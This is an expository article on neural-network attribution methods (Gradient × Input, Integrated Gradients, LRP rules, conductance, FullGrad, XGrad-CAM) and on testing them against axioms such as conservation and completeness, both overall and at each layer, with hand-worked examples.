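# Axiomatic tests of neural network explanations, at the output and layer by layer

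## Attribution methods and what it means to test them by axioms

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input a score. If the network classifies a photograph as a boat, a pixel's score is positive if the pixel raised the evidence for a boat, negative if it lowered it, and near zero if it made no difference. Laid over the photograph, the scores form a heatmap. Engineers use these heatmaps for debugging, and sometimes find that a network with excellent test results has learned the wrong thing. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, mentions a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the image.

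Heatmaps can be wrong, and it is hard to tell when they are. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Usually there is no list of correct scores to settle such a disagreement. Researchers can instead write down properties that any good explanation should have, called axioms, and work out which methods have them. An overall test checks an axiom on the finished explanation, at the input. A layer-wise test checks the same axiom on the scores at a layer inside the network, or on a single step between two layers, so it can also show where an explanation goes wrong.

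### Neurons, layers and gradients

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a list of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer below (their activations), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Write $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ for the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ for the bias of $k$. Then

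$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k) = \max(0, z_k).$$

The nonlinear function in most of what follows is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The inputs $x_i$ are the activations of the lowest layer. The top layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, whose raw value is the class's logit. The network then converts logits into probabilities, but attribution methods normally explain the logit, so $f(x)$ denotes the logit here.

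The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of them the rate at which the output changes when one input changes a little and the others stay put. Software computes it from the top down, by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k},$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}'$ is 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one. So a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear functions. As long as the same neurons stay active the gradient is constant, and it can jump when the input crosses a line where some neuron switches on or off.

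### What a score measures

Attribution is easy for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Input $i$ contributes its term in the sum, $w_i x_i$, and the bias $b$ belongs to no input.

Even in this case, one might want to know either how sensitive the output is to each input or how much each input contributed to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity, and they show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives that input's contribution. If the person put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000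 of the resulting \$115,000 and the second for \$10,000. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, make the same distinction for images. A heatmap of squared derivatives marks the pixels that would make a digit belong more or less to its class if they changed, whereas people mostly want to know what makes it belong there at all.

**Gradient × Input** carries the linear recipe over to any differentiable network:

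$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

There is a decent argument for it in one special case, a ReLU network without biases. Such a network satisfies $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every $t \ge 0$, because scaling the input scales every activation by the same factor. Montavon and colleagues show that one can then expand $f$ around a point very close to the origin, on the same linear piece as $x$. The higher-order terms vanish, and the first-order terms are exactly the products above.

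Outside that case, a single derivative can be badly unrepresentative. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, so Gradient × Input gives the function's only input a score of 0.034.

**Integrated Gradients**, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, averages the derivative along the way instead of reading it off at the end. The user picks a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of information (often all zeros), and moves in a straight line from there to $x$:

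$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. On the saturating curve, this sum recovers the full 0.993.

Attribution scores depend on the choice of baseline. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), another example from Sarpong and Commey. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second input changes between the baseline and the point. Neither result is wrong, since the output of 1 requires both inputs and the function alone does not determine how to divide it between them. The size of modern networks makes correct attributions harder to identify (VGG-16, a standard image classifier from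 2014, has 138 million weights), but the problem is more basic than size, because even perfect knowledge of every weight would not give the product $x_1 x_2$ a unique division.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output value and moves it down through the network one layer at a time. The output neuron's score, which the LRP literature calls its relevance, is $f(x)$. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed, and a lower neuron adds up all the shares that arrive. In the general form that Samek and colleagues give,

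$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_l z_{lk} + b_k}\, R_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the upper layer, $l$ over the lower one, and $z_{jk}$ measures how much neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$. The bias sits in the denominator, so it takes a share like any other contributor, and nothing below receives that share.

Members of the family differ in their choice of $z_{jk}$ and in small changes to the denominator. For convenience, we treat the bias as an extra lower neuron, number 0, with activation 1 and weight $b_k$. We write $(\cdot)^+$ for the positive part of a number, which is the number itself if positive and zero otherwise.

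| Rule | Share of $R_k$ that goes to neuron $j$ |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}}$ |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_l a_l w_{lk}}$ |
| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l (w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}$ |
| z+ (LRP-α1β0) | $\dfrac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+}$ |

LRP-0 uses the signed contributions unchanged. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large, with opposite signs. LRP-ε adds a small term of the same sign to the denominator, which keeps the shares bounded but absorbs some relevance, mostly from neurons with weak net input. LRP-γ increases the influence of positive weights by an amount set by the constant γ. The z+ rule discards negative contributions. For non-negative activations, such as those from a ReLU layer, LRP-γ approaches the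 z+ rule as γ goes to infinity.

Practitioners mix these rules within one network. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the very top layers, LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output, and LRP-γ or its relatives for the convolutional layers below. They favour positive contributions mostly for practical reasons, because it is difficult to tell whether an individual pixel contributed positively or negatively through a deep stack of convolutional layers.

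### Why LRP-0 and Gradient × Input agree

LRP-0 and Gradient × Input give the same scores on ReLU networks, although LRP-0 divides up the output and Gradient × Input uses a derivative. Ancona and colleagues prove this by working down through the layers, and credit two groups with earlier proofs, both from 2016.

The claim is that at every layer the LRP-0 relevance of neuron $j$ equals $a_j \cdot \partial f/\partial a_j$. At the output this is immediate, since the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for the upper of two layers, so that $R_k = a_k \cdot \partial f/\partial a_k$. Putting this into the rule gives

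$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

For a ReLU neuron, the ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}'(z_k)$. (At $z_k = 0$ the ratio is undefined and we set it to zero; in practice the ε term handles this case.) With that substitution, the sum on the right is the chain rule, so $R_j = a_j \cdot \partial f/\partial a_j$, and the claim holds one layer further down. Repeating this step down to the input gives Gradient × Input.

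The equality also holds for networks with biases, because $z_k$ already includes them, provided each bias keeps its own share of the relevance. Sarpong and Commey state it only for networks without biases. The proof does require the ReLU. For another nonlinear function $g$, the ratio $g(z)/z$ replaces the derivative, and the two can differ greatly. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50 while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε stopped giving meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid neurons, and they suspect that these very large ratios are the cause.

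The proof also supplies scores for hidden neurons, at no extra cost. Cut the network at any layer, treat the activations there as the inputs of the part above, and $a_j \cdot \partial f/\partial a_j$ is Gradient × Input for that upper part. Both methods are therefore backward passes that one can stop and inspect anywhere. Integrated Gradients has a hidden-layer version as well, called conductance, which keeps the straight path from baseline to input and counts only the effect that flows through one neuron $h$:

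$$R_h = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the current point of the path.

### A network that computes a maximum

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to do all of this by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad f = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3).$$

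The network has no biases. For non-negative inputs, $h_1 + h_2$ is the distance between them and $h_3$ is their sum. Half the total of these two quantities is the larger input, so $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. The scores below come from applying the formulas above by hand.

At the input (3, 2), the hidden activations are 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 3. Each hidden neuron contributes half its activation to the output. None of these contributions is negative, so in the first backward step every LRP rule except LRP-ε assigns the same scores: 0.5 for $h_1$, 0 for $h_2$ and 2.5 for $h_3$. Conductance with a zero baseline also gives these scores. For $h_3$, it computes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5.

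The methods diverge in the last step, from the hidden layer to the inputs. LRP-0 divides $h_1$'s score of 0.5 in proportion to the inputs' contributions, +3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$. These sum to 1, so $x_1$ receives 1.5 and $x_2$ receives −1. It divides $h_3$'s score of 2.5 in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 1.5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The totals are 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Gradient × Input must agree, and it does, because near (3, 2) the function is just $x_1$ and its gradient is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives (3, 0), because $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$ along the line from the origin and the gradient never changes. The final score of 0 for $x_2$ is the sum of −1 through $h_1$ and +1 through $h_3$, a cancellation that the total alone does not show.

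The z+ rule drops the −2. All of $h_1$'s score goes to $x_1$, $h_3$ divides as before, and the totals are 2 and 1.

| Method | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, LRP-0 | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 3, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 3, 0 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| z+ rule | 0.5, 0, 2.5 | 2, 1 |

LRP-γ falls in between, and raising γ from zero moves the scores steadily from (3, 0) towards (2, 1). LRP-ε changes the scores differently. With ε = 1 in the last step only, $h_1$ loses half its score and the much more active $h_3$ loses a sixth, which leaves 2 for $x_1$ and about 0.33 for $x_2$.

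Deep Taylor decomposition offers a way to see (2, 1) as more than a side effect of deleting a minus sign. In this framework, which Samek and colleagues connect to the LRP rules, each neuron gets its own small linear expansion around a reference point. A lower neuron's score then reflects how far it is from that reference. LRP-0 uses the origin as its reference, so it compares (3, 2) with (0, 0). The reference for the z+ rule comes from shrinking only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero. For $h_1$ that point is (2, 2), where $x_1$ no longer exceeds $x_2$. Between that point and (3, 2), $x_1$ changes by 1 and $x_2$ does not change, so the whole 0.5 belongs to $x_1$. Both comparisons are reasonable, so neither pair of scores is obviously the right one.

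### Evaluation without an answer key

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides evaluations of attribution methods into empirical and axiomatic. An empirical evaluation measures how well a method performs, either on an artificial problem with a built-in right answer or by changing the input and observing the output. An axiomatic evaluation specifies what an ideal method should do, then checks whether the method does it.

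Deleting pixels is the usual empirical test. A program removes the pixels one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records how fast the output falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour. On the max network, this test can't distinguish (3, 0) from (2, 1), because a deletion curve depends only on the ranking and both explanations rank $x_1$ first. In both cases the output falls from 3 to 2 to 0, even though the first explanation gives $x_2$ no credit and the second gives it a third.

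When the rankings differ, which method looks better can depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which scores a pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel alone is set to zero. They tested both on a network that recognised handwritten digits, using an image of a 0. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which looks sensible because an empty middle is a good clue for a 0. When pixels were removed in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking changed the output more at first, and Integrated Gradients' ranking changed it more only after about 20 pixels had been removed. They suggest this is because occlusion considers each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of pixels. They also caution against judging such cases by eye, because people favour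 heatmaps that match their expectations, so a faithful method could look bad if the network works in an unexpected way.

Pixel deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Training a new network on the damaged images addresses this problem but requires a separate training run for every point on the curve. The result also depends on the colour used to fill the holes. As Markus and colleagues point out, empirical tests cannot separate the network's performance from the explanation's. If a heatmap highlights the grass around a cow, the method may have failed, or the network may be using the grass.

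Testing by axioms avoids most of these problems. One can prove that a method satisfies an axiom, and Sarpong and Commey stress that such a proof stays valid whatever the dataset or benchmark. A counterexample, which can be very small, is just as conclusive in showing that a method violates the axiom. However, somebody has to choose the axioms. Markus and colleagues consider this the main drawback, since it is difficult to say what one expects from an attribution, and Samek and colleagues note that the field has no generally accepted set of axioms. Even an axiom that sounds reasonable can be too strong. Ancona and colleagues define a property, Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every group of $n$ inputs, the group's scores add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. At (3, 2), zeroing $x_1$ lowers the maximum by 1, and zeroing $x_2$ does not lower it at all. Scores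 of (3, 0) overstate the first effect by 2, and scores of (2, 1) overstate each effect by 1, although both pairs correctly add up to the drop of 3 when both inputs are zeroed. The difficulty is that one number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study can satisfy the property for all group sizes unless the network behaves linearly.

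The two approaches can be combined. Ancona and colleagues turned their unattainable property into a measurement by drawing a hundred random groups of inputs of each size and correlating the summed scores with the actual changes in the output. Occlusion did best for single inputs and got steadily worse as the groups grew. *Do Explanations Explain* (2022) combines the approaches differently, using the network itself to generate inputs with a known effect on the output, then running controlled experiments on those inputs to check whether a method conforms to an axiom.

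In a 2019 axiomatic comparison, Grégoire Montavon tested two popular explanation techniques, one that computes gradients and one that propagates scores backward, for three properties. Conservation requires the scores to add up to the output. Continuity requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same explanation, even if their internal structures differ. Montavon tested each property on the overall explanation and again at intermediate layers, where one can see how the explanation forms.

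The max network illustrates what the intermediate layers can add. An overall test can use only the input scores, (3, 0) versus (2, 1). The hidden scores are identical, so the methods' difference at this input arises in a single step, between the hidden layer and the inputs. Most of it comes from how the methods divide neuron $h_1$'s score of 0.5 between contributions of +3 and −2.

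## Conservation: do the scores add up at every layer?

Both explanations of the max network, (3, 0) and (2, 1), add up to its output of 3, so both satisfy conservation, the first of the three properties in Montavon's *Gradient-Based Vs. Propagation-Based Explanations* (2019). Conservation is useful because it gives the scores a unit. If the output is 3 and a pixel scores 1.5, the pixel accounts for half the evidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, think conservation matters most when people use the output as a number rather than just to pick the top class, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data.

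### One neuron, one layer, the whole network

Suppose neuron $k$ has the score $R_k$, and write $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the part of it that goes to neuron $j$ in the layer below. Conservation at neuron $k$ means that the parts add up to the whole:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k.$$

Conservation between a layer and the one below it means that the scores in both layers have the same sum, $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$. Conservation for the whole network means that the input scores add up to the output, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$.

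If every neuron conserves, so does the step. A lower neuron's score is the sum of the parts it receives, so

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k.$$

If every step conserves the total score, the scores in each layer add up to $f(x)$, because the output neuron starts with a score of $f(x)$.

Neither implication works in reverse. One neuron can pass on 1 too much while its neighbour passes on 1 too little, and the layer total will still be right. Likewise, one step can lose 2 and the next can gain 2, and the overall total will still be right. An overall test checks only the last of these equations, so it misses both kinds of cancellation.

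LRP's designers built conservation into the method, starting at the single neuron. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, states the strict form of the principle, in which the relevances in each layer sum exactly to the prediction score. Samek and colleagues write an approximate equality instead, since even a linear model has a bias that doesn't belong to any input.

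### Completeness is a different requirement

Completeness compares the scores with a change in the output, not with the output itself:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}).$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies conservation for any baseline $\bar{x}$. Along the straight path from $\bar{x}$ to the input $x$, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating each term along the path gives one input's score, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores sum to the total change in output. The function need not be differentiable everywhere, and networks of ReLU, sigmoid and pooling layers are smooth enough.

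Conservation and completeness require the same total when the output at the baseline is zero, and different totals otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. For $f(x) = x + 5$ at $x = 2$, a conserving method must give the only input a score of 7, including 5 for a constant that the input doesn't influence, while a complete method with a zero baseline gives it 2. So exact conservation is not obviously desirable in a network with biases, and a method whose scores differ from the output by a constant may be reasonable.

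When the input and the baseline differ in a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the entire change in the output. Gradient × Input violates this requirement on saturating functions such as $1 - e^{-5x}$.

### Why Gradient × Input conserves without biases

Functions with the scaling property of a bias-free ReLU network, $f(tx) = t f(x)$ for every $t > 0$, are called positively homogeneous of degree one. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives conservation almost immediately. Differentiate both sides with respect to $t$, using the chain rule on the left:

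$$\sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = f(x).$$

Setting $t = 1$ turns the left side into the sum of the Gradient × Input scores, which therefore equals the output. This requires the derivatives to exist at $x$, so it excludes inputs where the function has a kink.

The same argument works at every hidden layer, because the part of the network above it has no biases either. So the scores $a_j \cdot \partial f/\partial a_j$ sum to $f(x)$ at every layer.

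The degree matters. The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is homogeneous of degree two, since doubling both inputs quadruples the output. At (1, 1), Gradient × Input scores each input 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1. In general the total is the degree times the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show that dividing each score by the degree gives Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, which here means one half for each input. They also list the common components that keep a network at degree one once its biases are gone: leaky ReLU, convolutions, and max and average pooling. (Attention and layer normalization do not, so in transformers the sums can fail even without biases.)

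### The gap that biases leave

Most networks do have biases, and a small trick brings them under the same theorem. Give every bias an input of its own, $c_k$, which always equals 1, so that neuron $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k c_k$. Now choose any layer and scale its activations by $t$, together with all the $c_k$ above it. The output scales by $t$ as well, so Euler's theorem applies to the enlarged set of inputs. Since $\partial f/\partial c_k = b_k\, \partial f/\partial z_k$,

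$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} + \sum_{k \text{ above}} b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}.$$

The first sum adds up the scores of the neurons in the chosen layer. The second runs over all neurons above that layer and is the gap between the first sum and the output. For Gradient × Input at any layer, this gap is exactly the total contribution of the biases above, where a bias's contribution is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this decomposition for the input layer. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, prove the formula for an arbitrary layer by working down from the top one layer at a time.

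Moving down one layer adds only that step's biases to the gap, so the difference between the totals at adjacent layers is the contribution of the biases between them. A layer-wise test can therefore show where conservation fails.

"Bias" here includes more than a network's explicit bias parameters. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using running averages from training, acts like another set of biases once training is over. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. They treat other nonlinear functions the same way. At a given $z$, they write $g(z) = g'(z)\,z + b_g$ and count the remainder $b_g$ as a bias. The remainder is zero for a ReLU, but for a sigmoid at $z = 0$ it is 0.5, the neuron's entire output. The formula then holds for any network, but only because "bias" is defined to include whatever the gradient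 term doesn't account for.

### Two leaks that cancel

The smallest interesting case has one input and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x) = 2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1) + 2.$$

At $x = 2$ the hidden neuron's activation is 5 and the output is 12. The derivative of the output with respect to the hidden neuron is 2, so the hidden score is 5 × 2 = 10. The derivative with respect to the input is 6, so the input score is 2 × 6 = 12.

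An overall test passes because the top and bottom totals are both 12. A layer-wise test fails at both steps because the totals from top to bottom are 12, 10 and 12. The total falls by 2 at the first step because the calculation leaves out the output bias, which contributes 2. It then rises by 2 because the calculation also leaves out the hidden bias of −1, which contributes −1 × 2 = −2.

The layer-wise test reveals from a single input a problem that the overall test can miss. Wherever the hidden neuron is active, the two biases cancel and the function is $6x$, so 12 is a good score for the only input. At $x = 0.2$ the neuron is off and the gradient is 0, so the input's score is 0 even though the output is 2. Somebody who ran the overall test on a thousand inputs, all above one third, would see every one pass and could reasonably conclude that the method conserves on this network.

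The size of the overall gap can also mislead, because contributions of opposite sign partly cancel. If the output bias were 3 instead of 2, the output would be 13 and the input score would still be 12. The overall gap would be 1, smaller in size than either of its contributions, 3 and −2. Srinivas and Fleuret use a network of the same form to point out that the input gradient does not depend on the output bias. With an output bias of 200, the output would be 210 and the input score would still be 12.

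### Biases and ε in LRP

LRP-0 gives the same scores on this network, 10 and then 12, but it also assigns the remainder at each step to the bias. In the first step, the hidden neuron contributes 10 and the bias 2, so the output's relevance of 12 divides into 10 and 2. In the second step, the input contributes 6 and the bias −1, which sum to 5, so the hidden neuron's score of 10 divides in proportion into 12 and −2. Relevance is therefore conserved at every neuron, and LRP-0 passes the test, only if one counts the biases' shares, which do not appear in the heatmap.

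The stabilizer ε absorbs relevance without passing it to any other neuron. A neuron with net input $z_k > 0$ loses the fraction $\epsilon/(z_k + \epsilon)$ of its score. According to Samek and colleagues, the rule deliberately gives up some conservation for a better signal-to-noise ratio, since it suppresses neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

The example works out as follows for four versions of the rule. (The numbers come from applying the formulas by hand, with ε = 1 in both steps.)

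| Rule | Hidden score | Input score | Share of output bias, hidden bias | Absorbed by ε in step 1, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | 12 | 2, −2 | none |
| LRP-ε | 9.23 | 9.23 | 1.85, −1.54 | 0.92, 1.54 |
| z+ rule | 10 | 10 | 2, 0 | none |
| LRP-0, biases left out of the denominator | 12 | 12 | none | none |

In each row, the input score and the entries in the last two columns add up to 12. In the second step of the LRP-ε row, the total stays at 9.23 only because ε happens to remove exactly as much as the negative bias adds. A test of layer totals can miss changes that cancel like this, just as an overall test can, and they are visible only in the itemised shares. The z+ rule is more predictable because it gives negative biases nothing and positive biases a positive share. If the output is positive, the total can therefore only stay the same or shrink from layer to layer towards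 the input.

The last row always satisfies conservation, but it is arguably the worst of the four, because leaving the bias out of the denominator gives its share to the other contributors. The effect is small here, but in a neuron where the inputs contribute 0.1 and the bias contributes 10, the inputs would receive all 10.1.

### Giving the biases their own scores

Srinivas and Fleuret report the gap as scores for the biases. Their full-gradient representation contains a score for each input and each bias, and these sum to the output. For the example at $x = 2$, the scores are 12 for the input, −2 for the hidden bias and 2 for the output bias. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the curve is flat, the input gets 0 and the outer constant gets the whole output of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to choosing a baseline because the scores then depend only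 on the network and the input. The drawback is that scores like those for the saturating function attribute the output to a constant without explaining what the input did.

They also argue that no heatmap over the inputs alone could do as well. On each of its linear pieces, a ReLU network with $D$ inputs computes $w \cdot x + b$, which has $D + 1$ parameters, whereas a heatmap has only $D$ numbers. They want a heatmap that stays the same while the input stays on one piece, and that determines the output when combined with the input. (They call the second property completeness, though it is looser than the definition above.) In general no heatmap has both properties, because some pieces with different parameters will share a heatmap. Strictly, this argument requires the heatmap to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise $D + 1$ real numbers can be encoded in $D$.

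Integrated Gradients is complete in the usual sense, so it gives up the first property, and they show that the result can look odd. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2), and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the inputs reverses between the first point and the last, even though all three points lie on the piece where the first input has three times the weight of the second. Whether this counts against Integrated Gradients depends on what one wants to know. The scores describe the whole path from the baseline, and the second input has the larger weight on the early part of that path.

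A full-gradient explanation of a large network has too many numbers to inspect, so Srinivas and Fleuret condense it into a heatmap called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so its bias contributions have a spatial layout and form a small image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each of these images to the range 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the input, and adds everything up. It omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no spatial layout. After these steps, the scores no longer add up exactly to the network's output, as they do in the full explanation. On VGG-16 with batch normalization, FullGrad did better than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods at identifying pixels whose removal barely changes the output. A version that kept the signs did better on a different task, erasing parts of a handwritten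 8 to turn it into a 3, but worse on the main image benchmarks.

### Removing the biases

Hesse and colleagues instead train networks without biases. Such a network is homogeneous, so its gradient is constant along the line from the origin to the input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient along that line and multiplies it by the input, so it gives the same result as Gradient × Input, which therefore conserves at every layer. Gradient × Input needs only one gradient, whereas they found that Integrated Gradients needs about 128 to converge. They wanted the speed for training, where penalising a network for relying on the wrong features requires a new attribution at every step.

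They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, with and without biases:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Gradient × Input vs Integrated Gradients, with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

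The last two columns give the mean relative difference between the two methods' scores. With biases, the scores are very different. Without them, the remaining difference is numerical error in approximating the integral. Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, less than earlier work on the importance of biases had suggested. It also means that dimming an image by a constant factor scales all the logits equally, so the bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy at low contrast, while the ordinary one lost much of it.

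Removing the biases is the cleanest of the responses, but it solves the problem by changing the network, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use. A bias-free network must also output zero for a zero input, and the method requires a zero baseline, which tends to give low scores to features close to zero even when they matter. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether each new model works without biases.

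### Choosing weights at a single layer

Some methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, produce their heatmap at one late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Such a layer consists of several hundred feature maps, small images that each show where in the photograph some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its gradient, averaged over the map's positions, and adds the weighted maps together. Fu and colleagues asked which weights would come closest to satisfying two axioms at that layer, conservation and what they call sensitivity. Sensitivity requires each weighted map's total to equal the drop in the class score when that map is set to zero.

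Ignoring the bias terms, which are hard to optimise, they arrive at a weighted average of the gradients:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{u} \frac{F_k(u)}{\sum_{v} F_k(v)}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial F_k(u)},$$

where $F_k(u)$ is the activation of map $k$ at position $u$. Positions where the map is more active count for more. Multiply the map by this weight and sum over its positions, and the denominator cancels, leaving $\sum_u F_k(u)\,\partial f/\partial F_k(u)$. So XGrad-CAM, as they call the method, has the same total as Gradient × Input at that layer, and it misses the output by the bias gap and nothing else.

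They measured the gap between each method's total and the class score on ImageNet photographs, at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Grad-CAM's total was off by 30% of the class score on average, and XGrad-CAM's by 5%. Ablation-CAM, which gets its weights by zeroing each map in turn, was off by 15%, and Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses only positive gradients, by far more than 100%. By the earlier argument, the 5% directly measures how much the biases above that layer contribute. That is reassuringly small, but VGG-16 has only three layers with biases above that point, and the figure doesn't measure the gap at lower layers.

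Better conservation brought little improvement on other tests. When Fu and colleagues masked the most highlighted fifth of each image, the classifier's confidence fell by 49.1% with XGrad-CAM, 46.9% with Grad-CAM and 49.4% with Grad-CAM++, which conserves worst. They also asked five people to say which of two objects in a photograph a heatmap was highlighting. Accuracy was about 70% for XGrad-CAM, 71% for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++. They suggest that Grad-CAM++ may have scored so low because it violates the axioms. Perhaps it did, but the same people did no better with XGrad-CAM than with Grad-CAM, even though its conservation error is 5% rather than 30%.

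### Conductance keeps one total at every layer

The remaining option is to give up on the output and preserve the difference from a baseline at every layer. Conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, does this by splitting Integrated Gradients among the neurons of a hidden layer. Summing its formula over all neurons $h$ of the layer gives

$$\sum_h R_h = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \sum_h \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

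By the chain rule, the inner sum is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the right side is the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, which equals $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. The same result holds for any layer that no connection bypasses.

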